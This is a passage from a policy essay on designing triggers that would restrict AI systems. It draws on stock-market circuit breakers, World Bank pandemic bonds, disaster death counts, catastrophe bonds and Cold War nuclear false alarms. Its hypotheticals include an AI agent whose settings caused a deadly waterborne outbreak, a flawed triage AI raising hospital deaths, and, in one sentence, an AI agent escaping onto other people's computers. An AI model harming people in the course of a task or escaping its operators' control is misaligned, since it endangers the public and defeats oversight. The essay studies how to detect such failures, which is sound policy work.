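The 7 and 13 percent thresholds can each halt trading only once a day. According to NYSE, its exchanges reopen with auctions, which combine buy and sell orders for each stock to find a single price at which to restart. Prices don't have to recover first. The rule therefore has a definite reset, which H.R. 9917 lacks.

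### The four halts of March 2020

The present rule first fired as Covid-19 spread, and it fired four times in ten days. The MWCB Working Group's report gives the times and the falls in the S&P 500:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
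| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time each day. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date), still halted trading manually. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. After each halt ended, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes.

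The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, who was less convinced. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold and suggested that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. On this view, prices were falling because the pandemic had made companies less valuable.

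### China's four days

China introduced its own rule at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. The indicator was the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A move of 5 percent in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent ended trading for the day (BOFIT, 2016). The American rule had halted trading at almost the same percentages in October 1997.

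The index triggered both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day. According to a UBS Securities analysis published by cnyes (2016), the index was down about 4 percent for most of the morning, and its loss reached 5 percent 13 minutes into the afternoon session. After the halt, the loss reached 7 percent in six minutes. Those six minutes were about 4 percent of the day's trading time but accounted for 11 percent of its turnover in the index's shares. UBS thought investors hurried to sell because they feared they would soon be unable to.

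The regulator defended the rule the next day. In a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), it said the halt had given investors some time to cool off.

On January 7 the market opened lower and reached the 5 percent threshold at 9:42 a.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). Trading resumed at 9:57 and lasted about two more minutes before the 7 percent threshold closed the market, which had traded for less than 15 minutes that day. Tang (2016) reports that the index was down 5.38 percent at the first halt and 7.21 percent at the second, because trades continued while computers calculated the index and processed the order to stop.

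That evening the regulator suspended the rule. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump, but told reporters that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect," according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Kankanews (2016) reports that Deng also acknowledged a "magnet effect," in which investors sell early as the index nears a threshold, which pushes it there faster.

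Besides the rule, investors were worried that week about weak economic data and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. These worries could explain why the index fell 5 percent, but they don't easily explain why the last 2 percentage points took six minutes on one day and two minutes on the other.

### Why close thresholds invite a rush

China set its first threshold low enough for fairly ordinary bad days to trigger it. Teo (2016) reported an estimate that the rule could fire on 15 percent of trading days, about 36 days a year. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent or more during a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, about once every four years.

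The short distance between the thresholds made matters worse. For a price that moves at random with no trend, the chance of falling a further *b* percent before the close is roughly

2 × Φ(−b / (σ√t))

Here σ is the standard deviation of a full day's price change, *t* is the fraction of the trading day remaining, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Suppose σ is 2.5 percent and half the day remains. The market then has about a 26 percent chance of falling another 2 points, the distance between the Chinese thresholds, and about a 0.07 percent chance of falling another 6 points, the distance between the first two American thresholds.

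These figures assume that nobody reacts to the rule. But an investor in Shanghai who had to repay a loan that day could not take a one-in-four risk of being unable to sell, and would sell as soon as trading resumed. Other investors could foresee such sales and try to sell first. An investor with the same loan in New York would have had much less reason to rush to sell after a 7 percent halt.

### How a possible halt lowers prices beforehand

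*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. The figures below come from a 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, in which the market closes for the rest of the day after a 5 percent fall.

The model has one stock, which pays a single sum at the end of the day, and news about that sum arrives continuously. Optimists expect a larger payment than pessimists do, and borrow from them to buy more of the stock. Without a halt rule, the price *S* is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their shares of total wealth:

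1/S = w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂

If optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while pessimists value it at $98, the price is $99.80.

Now suppose the market is about to close. An optimist who has borrowed to buy stock won't be able to sell during the closure, and bad news could wipe out everything the optimist owns. Optimists therefore repay their loans before the close and keep only as much stock as their own money can buy. Pessimists have to hold the rest, which they will do only if the price falls to $98. The price has dropped by almost 2 percent without any bad news, even though pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

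Investors expect this drop, so as the price nears the threshold, optimists start to reduce their borrowing, which lowers the price before the market closes. Bad news now reduces the expected payment and also makes a closure more likely, so the price reacts to it more strongly. In the draft's example, a quarter of the way through the day, daily volatility reaches 6 percent at the threshold, compared with a peak of about 3.2 percent without the rule. Larger swings make the price more likely to hit the threshold, which is the magnet effect.

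The effect weakens later in the day, when a closure would be shorter. Three-quarters of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is 4.5 percent. A 15-minute halt should also have a smaller effect because it is short.

The model also suggests that a regulator who relies on price records from before a rule existed may set the threshold too tight, because large falls will be more common once the rule is in place. Anyone who tied AI restrictions to share prices would have only such records to use.

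Halts also have benefits in the model. They make daily price swings over 6 percent less common, although swings of 4.5 to 6 percent become more common. Chen and colleagues conclude that a halt rule can make investors better or worse off overall. It harms people who trade to share risk, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. The draft's results also depend on optimists needing to borrow. If they are rich enough to own the whole market without loans, the rule can raise prices and reduce volatility.

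### The evidence, and the defense of halts

Chen and colleagues tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports that as the market neared a threshold, volatility rose faster and faster, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts this pattern, but markets usually become more volatile as they fall even without a halt rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the rule caused.

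WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts rather than rush to trade. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect at the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. The index fell 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching 7 percent, and 12.18 percent on March 16 without reaching 13 percent.

Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rule, and three of the four halts are poor tests of it because traders had little time during the regular session to see them coming. Those three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and on March 16 trading had lasted about one second. Traders had more time on March 18, when prices slid for two hours.

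Studies of individual Chinese shares also disagree. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports a magnet effect, while *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calms as a share nears its daily limit. Overall, the evidence for a magnet effect is strongest where thresholds are tight and reaching the next one closes the market for the day. It is weak for the current American thresholds of 7 and 13 percent.

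The main argument for halts is that they give information time to spread. In a fast fall, buyers may stay away because they don't know what other people know or what price they will get. Chen and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Greenwald and Stein, who argued that a halt can help by letting traders learn more before they commit. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that brokers can use the time to contact clients for instructions or more collateral. But it also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers at the time of the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest losses.

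More recent results are mixed but mildly favorable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the March 2020 halts, but that the halts also attracted buyers for the shares that had fallen furthest. Li and Yao judged that the halts helped to stabilize the market overall. *European Securities and Markets Authority Publishes Evidence* (Shearman & Sterling) summarizes a European study of 10,000 halts in 2016, which found much lower volatility afterwards but wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Volatility would have fallen somewhat anyway, because halts occur when it is unusually high.

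A halt may not need to last long. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic rule at CME paused futures trading for five seconds after a rapid 5 percent fall, and the wider market began to recover at about the same time.

### Would a crash work as a trigger for AI?

On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent. AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and that shares tied to AI data centers led the decline. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) reported another worry, that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

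The table compares that day's falls with several thresholds. The Dow figure comes from Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026), and the Nvidia figure from Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

| Threshold | Indicator | Fall on November 5 | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (present American rule) | S&P 500 | 4.4% | No |
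| 5% (China, 2016) | S&P 500 | 4.4% | No |
| 5% (China, 2016) | Nasdaq Composite | 5.5% | Yes |
| 7% | Nasdaq Composite | 5.5% | No |
| 7% | Nvidia shares | 9.3% | Yes |
| 350 and 550 points (1997) | Dow | More than 1,800 points | Yes, both |

Every "yes" would have been a false positive for a rule meant to detect an AI catastrophe. Investors were selling because they thought AI companies might earn less than they had hoped, and nobody attributed the fall to harm done by an AI system. A rule based on an index that gave more weight to AI companies would have been more likely to fire that day, because the index would have been more sensitive to those companies' ordinary business troubles.

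The first trading halt of March 2020 came before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, so a crash can be an early signal of a real catastrophe. But the S&P 500 rose 9.3 percent on March 13 and 6 percent on March 17, when the government and the Federal Reserve promised support, although the epidemic was far from over. Share prices reflect expected profits, which government aid can raise while people are still dying. American exchanges are also open for regular trading only 32.5 of the 168 hours in a week, and false news can move prices when there is no catastrophe.

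A rule that restricts AI services when share prices fall could also deepen the fall, because the restriction would reduce the earnings of companies that sell those services. A trading halt, by contrast, does not reduce what companies earn.

Suppose the rule restricts commercial AI services when the Nasdaq falls 7 percent. Companies that sell AI or supply its chips make up 40 percent of the index, and investors think a restriction would cut the value of those shares by 5 percent (both figures are illustrative). The restriction would then take about 2 more points off the index. If other news had already lowered the index by 5.5 percent, as on November 5, investors' expectations could determine whether the rule fired, even if the AI systems behaved identically. If investors expected no restriction, the fall could end at 5.5 percent and the rule would not fire. If they expected one, they would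 sell until the index was down about 7.5 percent, and their selling would trigger the rule.

The loop requires only that investors expect AI companies to lose money, whereas the magnet effect in Chen and colleagues' model depends on investors being unable to trade. The size of the expected loss would depend largely on how long the restriction might last. A single one-hour restriction would cost very little in sales, because an hour is about 0.01 percent of a year. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days, or about 5 percent of a year. Investors might also fear that customers would leave for good.

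The loop would be hardest to escape if the restriction lasted until the index recovered, because the restriction itself would be holding the index down. A restriction that ended after a fixed time, as a trading halt does, would avoid this problem.

Restricting AI could also remove buyers from the market. The MWCB Working Group found that the five largest participants usually accounted for more of the trading in the March 2020 reopening auctions than in the opening auctions. If such firms relied on a commercial AI service to price shares, restricting that service during a crash could keep them out of the market when other investors most needed someone to trade with.

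A rule could use an index that excludes AI companies, but banks and retailers buy AI services too, so this would only weaken the loop. Chen's advice to regulators on trading halts, given to Vereckey, suggests a better approach, which is to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not rely on price alone. If AI trading programs were flooding an exchange with abnormal orders, the exchange could block those programs without affecting chatbots. A market-wide halt already stops such programs along with all other traders, and China's regulator listed restraining automated trading among the purposes of its 2016 rule.

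## Pandemic bonds that paid out on death counts

Share prices can recover while people are still dying, so a rule meant to detect a catastrophe might count deaths instead. From 2017 to 2020 the World Bank ran an insurance scheme that counted deaths. Investors bought bonds from the Bank. If a disease outbreak met written conditions on deaths, spread, growth and time elapsed, the investors lost some or all of their money, which the Bank passed to the world's poorest countries.

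The Bank created the scheme after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people while donors were slow to send help. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said in 2017 that money would now go out "with the first case," according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020), but the bonds' conditions were much stricter.

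### What had to happen before investors lost money

The World Bank issued two classes of bond (World Bank, 2017). Class A covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid investors 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid more, 11.1 points above the benchmark, because investors were more likely to lose their money. The Bank also arranged swaps, insurance contracts with the same conditions. Together the bonds and swaps provided $275 million of cover in Class A and $150 million in Class B.

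The prospectus ran to 386 pages. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six conditions, all of which an outbreak had to meet:

- It had caused at least 250 cases, on a rolling count.
- It had killed at least 250 people in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of all cases.
- At least 20 people had died in each of two or more countries.
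- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

According to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, Class A had a higher threshold of 2,500 deaths and could lose only a sixth of its value to a coronavirus. For Ebola, the number of confirmed deaths also set the size of the payment. According to Artemis, a data provider for this market, the payment was 30 percent of Class B above 250 deaths, 60 percent above 750 and the whole amount at 2,500. It would therefore have been $45 million, $90 million or $150 million.

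The World Health Organization (WHO) supplied the figures, and AIR Worldwide, a risk-modeling company in Boston, checked them against the conditions for a payout. Neither the investors nor the recipients had a vote on whether the bonds paid out, although the WHO's figures depended on what governments reported.

### Ebola and the second country

An Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* records that confirmed deaths had passed the first threshold by December. The virus reached Uganda in June 2019. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) reports four deaths there, after a family crossed the border to seek treatment. The outbreak eventually killed almost 2,300 people in Congo, but the insurance paid nothing because deaths in Uganda never came near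 the required 20.

If the growth condition also held, another 16 deaths in Uganda could have released $90 million, but no number of further deaths in Congo could have. Insurance Journal reports that some investors asked whether bodies carried across the border would count.

### COVID-19, the 12-week wait and the growth test

COVID-19 met the conditions on deaths and spread fairly quickly. The other conditions caused most of the delay after that.

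| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | Official start of the outbreak under the bonds' terms |
| February 26, 2020 | China's deaths stand at 2,715, above the thresholds for both classes |
| February 27 | Iran's government reports 26 deaths, above the threshold for a second country |
| March 24 | Twelve weeks have passed |
| April 9 | AIR's first report finds that the growth condition has not been met |
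| April 16 | AIR's second report finds that the condition was met as of March 31 |
| April 27 | The facility's steering body divides the money among 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached them |

AIR's second report came seven weeks after Iran's announcement. By then COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people.

The growth test used total new cases across all the borrowing countries, including China. Artemis suggested that China's falling numbers might explain the first result. Suppose weekly cases fell from 10,000 to 5,000 in one large country while they rose from a combined 1,000 to 4,000 in fifty small ones. The total would fall from 11,000 to 9,000, and the test would show no growth even though cases in the small countries had quadrupled.

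Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, suggests that the growth condition may have been meant to show whether an outbreak was getting worse and to lower the price of the insurance by making a payout less likely. The 12 weeks may have been a compromise between speed and stable data, because early case reports are volatile. But Meenan notes that if new cases had followed a slightly different path, the bonds might easily have paid nothing.

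Investors lost a sixth of Class A, or $45.84 million, and all $150 million of Class B. The total was $195.84 million.

### The critics and the Bank's reply

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, objected that the scheme "waits for people to die" (quoted in Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, *The devil's in the detail*, 2025). She argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely, and that the Bank already had billions of dollars for emergencies. During the 2014 epidemic, waiting also raised the cost of an effective response, which the WHO estimated at $5 million in the first month and $490 million four months later. Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics found that only two of 60 past outbreaks would have released the insurance money, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid 19 response* (2020).

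The Bank replied that the insurance covered a worst case. Mukesh Chawla, who coordinated the facility, said in Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out* that it "has been operating the way it was designed to operate." Michael Bennett, another Bank official, told the Reuters reporter Strohecker that the bonds were meant for events that crossed borders. For smaller outbreaks, the facility had a separate "cash window" that donors could open at their discretion. The window paid $61.4 million toward two Ebola outbreaks in Congo.

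Madhav and colleagues largely accept this defense for Ebola. They argue that critics should have objected to the decision to insure only multi-country epidemics, which the trigger implemented correctly. The defense is weaker for COVID-19, which was the kind of event the insurance was meant to cover. The Bank says the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid out. But Meenan notes that 59 of those countries had already reported cases, and countries with few tests would have missed many more cases.

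The complaint that investors got too good a deal is weaker. Donors paid about $36 million a year for the cover, roughly 1.7 times the average payout of about $21 million a year implied by the expected losses that Artemis lists. Jamaica's hurricane bond of 2026 costs about 2.7 times its expected payout. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums in total and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, though a single payout in three years is little evidence of whether the price was fair.

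The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020. When Ebola struck Congo and Uganda in 2026, the Bank's *Ebola outbreak response Democratic Republic of Congo Uganda* (2026) described more conventional help, including a new $10 million grant for health services in Congo.

### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

AIR could finish its calculation within days because the WHO was already publishing counts of cases and deaths. Most disasters have no such count. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and by December the government's official toll was 64. In May 2018 a Harvard-led team that had surveyed about 3,300 households estimated that 4,645 additional people had died by the end of 2017. That August, researchers at George Washington University put the number at 2,975 for the period through February 2018. The government adopted their figure as its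 official toll, eleven months after the storm.

The 64 were deaths that officials had individually certified as caused by the storm. Someone crushed by a falling wall would normally be on that list. A diabetic whose insulin spoiled after the power failed would probably appear in the records as a natural death. The two larger figures are estimates of excess deaths, which include both:

excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected without the disaster

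Nobody can observe the second term, so it has to be estimated, and the simplest way is to average earlier years. *Modeling Excess Mortality and Interest Rates using Mixed Fractional Brownian Motions* (2025), which prices a bond linked to death rates, uses the average weekly death rates from 2015 to 2019 because those years predate COVID-19.

An average of past deaths can be a misleading baseline if the population has changed, and many people left Puerto Rico after the storm. Suppose a region of a million people normally has 2,500 deaths in three months, and 2,700 people die there in the three months after a hurricane. Compared with the usual number, that is 200 excess deaths. If a tenth of the population left at the start, with the same mix of ages as those who stayed, the expected number of deaths falls to 2,250 and the excess rises to 450.

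The Harvard team's survey did not rely on death certificates, but the households it reached had lost only a few dozen people after the storm, so the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 793 to 8,498 deaths.

These estimates take months partly because people whose dialysis or cancer treatment stops may die weeks later. Their death certificates then have to reach a registry that the disaster may have closed, and researchers need a new estimate of how many people still live in the area. A trigger rule set at 1,000 deaths would never have fired if it had counted only certified deaths. It would have fired after eight months if it had been based on the household survey, and after eleven if it had been based on the revised official toll.

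### Jamaica's bond and two hurricanes

Jamaica's catastrophe bond uses a physical measurement, the air pressure at a storm's center, so nobody has to count victims or damage. Stronger hurricanes have lower central pressure. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the current version uses a grid of 19 boxes covering the island and the surrounding waters, each with its own pressure threshold. The bond pays if a storm's track enters a box while the storm's central pressure is below that box's threshold.

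In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica, tearing off roofs and cutting power to much of the island. Its pressure did not fall to the thresholds set along its path, so the bond then in force paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa, a much stronger storm, hit Jamaica in October 2025. Nine days later AIR confirmed that the country would receive the full $150 million. AIR needed only the storm's pressure and path, which came from the US National Hurricane Center, according to the World Bank (2025).

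### Basis risk

Jamaica gets its money quickly because the bond does not measure what Jamaica has lost. The price of that speed is basis risk, which Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, define as the possibility of a mismatch between the insured party's losses and the payout. If *L* is the loss and *P(x)* is the payout when the indicator reads *x*, the mismatch is

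L − P(x)

A false negative occurs when the insured party suffers a disaster and its losses far exceed the insurance payout. A false positive occurs when the payout exceeds the losses.

Jamaica bought the bond for only the most extreme events and had other insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025). Some of Beryl's damage was therefore a loss Jamaica had chosen not to insure through the bond, so the lack of a payout was not simply a false negative. A clearer case of basis risk would be a slow, wet storm that did as much damage as Melissa through flooding while its central pressure stayed too high to trigger a payout. Jamaica has partly covered that gap through a regional insurer, which paid the country $70.8 million under a cyclone policy after Melissa and a further $21.1 million for heavy rain, according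 to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025).

The threshold also creates a mismatch between payouts and damage. Jamaica's 2026 bond provides $200 million of cover, and any payout is at least 30 percent of that. Suppose payouts in one box start at 950 millibars and reach the maximum at 920 (illustrative figures). Jamaica would receive nothing for a storm at 951 millibars, $60 million for one at 950, and $130 million for one at 935. A difference of one millibar does not cause $60 million of damage. A lower minimum payout would make the jump smaller.

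An indemnity trigger pays for the losses the insured party reports, which nearly eliminates basis risk. But it creates moral hazard, because the insured party can misreport its losses or take on more risk at the insurer's expense. Ery and Koch describe a trade-off in which physical triggers have the least moral hazard and the most basis risk, while indemnity triggers have the reverse. Their design for German windstorms is a compromise that combines measured wind speeds with estimates of how vulnerable buildings are and how much property is in each place.

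Such refinements can make a trigger track the harm more closely, but they also add assumptions that may be wrong. The pandemic bonds' growth test was meant to identify outbreaks that were still getting worse, and it may have failed on April 9 only because it included China.

Grid frequency, one possible trigger for AI, resembles a hurricane's pressure in that it can be measured quickly but doesn't show who was hurt. A count of deaths caused by AI is closer to an indemnity trigger. It measures part of the harm directly, but only after an investigation, and the company that runs the system will hold much of the evidence.

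### A trigger of ten deaths caused by AI

In the earlier waterworks example, engineers traced the outbreak to the agent 13 days after the tenth death. This was easier because the victims lived in three neighboring towns, the disease was known, and engineers could inspect the agent's settings. If the deaths had been spread over many hospitals, or had followed a power failure as many deaths after Hurricane Maria did, tracing them to the agent could have taken months.

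No single official could certify the death count. A doctor would record a bacterial infection on the death certificate, health officials would link the infection to the water, and engineers would link the water to the agent, all before the Homeland Security Secretary made the determination that H.R. 9917 requires. For the pandemic bonds, the WHO reported the figures and a separate organization, AIR, applied the rule. An AI law could also appoint an independent body to keep the tally, but that body would need investigators and access to the company's records, because it would mostly have to determine what caused the deaths, while AIR only had to do arithmetic.

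Counting excess deaths would not be a shortcut. About 59,000 people die in the United States in an ordinary week, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 240 (one standard deviation), so ten more deaths would be undetectable. They would stand out in a small area. If the three towns normally had 12 deaths in a fortnight, ten more would bring the total to 22, and chance alone would produce 22 or more in only about six fortnights in a thousand. But in a country divided into 10,000 such areas, chance would produce about 60 false positives every fortnight.

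A certified count could also be far below the real one. Puerto Rico's first official toll was about one forty-sixth of the later estimate. If investigators missed deaths caused by AI at the same rate, they would certify the tenth death after about 460 people had died. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for AI, but the count would probably still be too low, since investigators have to find evidence before adding a death. The pandemic bonds' requirement for confirmed cases had a similar bias. Madhav and colleagues point out that the poor and fragile countries most in need of the money often have the least laboratory capacity to confirm an outbreak.

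A late trigger is also worse for AI than for insurance. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays when Nipah, a virus found in South Asia, has killed 20 people. Forty people fall ill and 20 recover. Nineteen die within three weeks and the last dies a week later, so the policy pays just as the outbreak ends. The money can still cover the cost of the response. But a shutdown triggered by the tenth death an AI system caused would save nobody if engineers had already repaired the system, and it would take a working system away from its users.

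The count would miss some deaths caused by AI. Suppose hospitals use an AI system to decide which patients to see first, and a flaw raises the death rate among 100,000 patients from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. The flaw kills 100 people, ten times the threshold, but no doctor could say which of the 2,100 dead would have lived. The total would exceed the expected 2,000 by only about twice the usual random variation. Injuries would not count either, nor would an AI agent's escape onto other people's computers if someone found it before anyone died.

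## Nuclear false alarms and the Soviet Perimeter system

A count of deaths usually comes too late to prevent them. A nuclear warning system has to raise the alarm before the first explosion, using much weaker evidence. Both the American and Soviet systems have raised many false alarms.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two U.S. senators, describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and minutes later radars on the ground tracked the missile. The two methods measured different physical effects, so one could check the other. NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. A land-based Soviet missile would have needed about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could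 have taken much less.

Officers assessed a possible attack through three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the first, senior commanders joined the second, and the third, which nobody had ever convened, would have included the president. Officers held 78 first-level calls about possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or about two a week.

### Test data in 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from Soviet submarines. The attack looked realistic because it was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon, a backup post, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this made a local fault seem unlikely. But all four posts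 got their data from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was no stronger evidence of an attack than a single report.

*NORAD False Alarm*, by the White House aide Odom (1979), relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alarm for President Jimmy Carter. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Some of their data went straight to Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon, where officers noticed within a minute that it didn't match the warning. A second-level conference concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack.

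By then ten fighters had been ordered up, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright reports that missile crews had and that bomber crews went to their planes. Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately," according to the *National Security Policy* volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

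Many accounts blame the alarm on a technician who loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software under test had inexplicably reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had not reproduced the fault or established whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

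The Soviet Union had a similar accident in January 1978, described in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The commander of a radar site ran its combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, and a simulated attack from China appeared at every higher command center. The early-warning army's headquarters called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

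### A faulty chip in 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them a constant stream of messages. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the number soon jumped to 200, and that 2,020 more appeared six minutes after the first warning. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes and then showed 200. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed any missiles, so NORAD did not know what it was sending.

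The satellites and radars again showed no launches. The numbers also made no sense as an attack and differed between command posts. Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were false.

SAC's duty controller had already ordered bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. SAC's instructions required this on any sign of attack, because the bombers might not get away in time if crews waited until an attack was certain. No bomber taxied or took off, and the crews returned to barracks about half an hour after the first warning.

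The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under Pacific Command's procedures, such a conference was a reason to launch its airborne command post. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. AI rules could fail in the same way if one company's precaution triggered another's.

NORAD added software to catch the error and then ran the same equipment again to find the error's source. On June 6 the fault returned, the new software missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's report should be compared with the direct sensor data before the bombers were alerted. But GAO found in 1985 that false reports had not stopped.

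Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. But Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told in a 3 a.m. phone call that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive's version of Gates's account dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the number of missiles better.

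Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others correctly concluded that the order was a mistake, but they might have doubted a real order too.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer processing data from a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, could also see the satellite's picture, which showed no launch. He reported that the alarm was false.

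Petrov later explained that he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles, and distrusted the new system. The picture was a weak second source because it came from the same satellites as the alarm. Ground radars were independent, but they could not have detected any missiles until some minutes later. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that they showed nothing unusual. An official investigation blamed the way the software handled difficult lighting, and *C3I False Alarms* attributes the signal to sunlight reflected from clouds.

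Podvig thinks the common account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger, because the alarm had apparently already gone up the chain of command automatically and senior officers would probably have recognized it as false without him. Even if they had believed it, Soviet procedure allowed the leadership only to issue a "preliminary command," which opened the channels for a launch order. The order itself would normally wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Podvig's case is persuasive on procedure, but the evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure.

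### From the train pedal to the dead-man switch

Unlike these alarms, which all started with an incoming signal, a dead-man switch reacts when a signal stops. The classic example is a pedal or handle that a train driver must hold in position. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on.

The pedal detects pressure, which is only a proxy for the driver's alertness. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed, killing him and six passengers. Many trains therefore also require the driver to press a button or move a control at intervals, which an unconscious person can't do.

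A dead man's switch responds to a lost signal without identifying the cause. On a train, it applies the brakes whether the driver has died or let go by accident, which is acceptable because a stopped train is usually safe. AI versions, such as expiring chip licenses, assume that a stopped computer is usually safe too. The same design would be dangerous for nuclear weapons, because a switch that launched missiles whenever it lost contact with headquarters could start a war over a broken cable.

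### What is known about Perimeter

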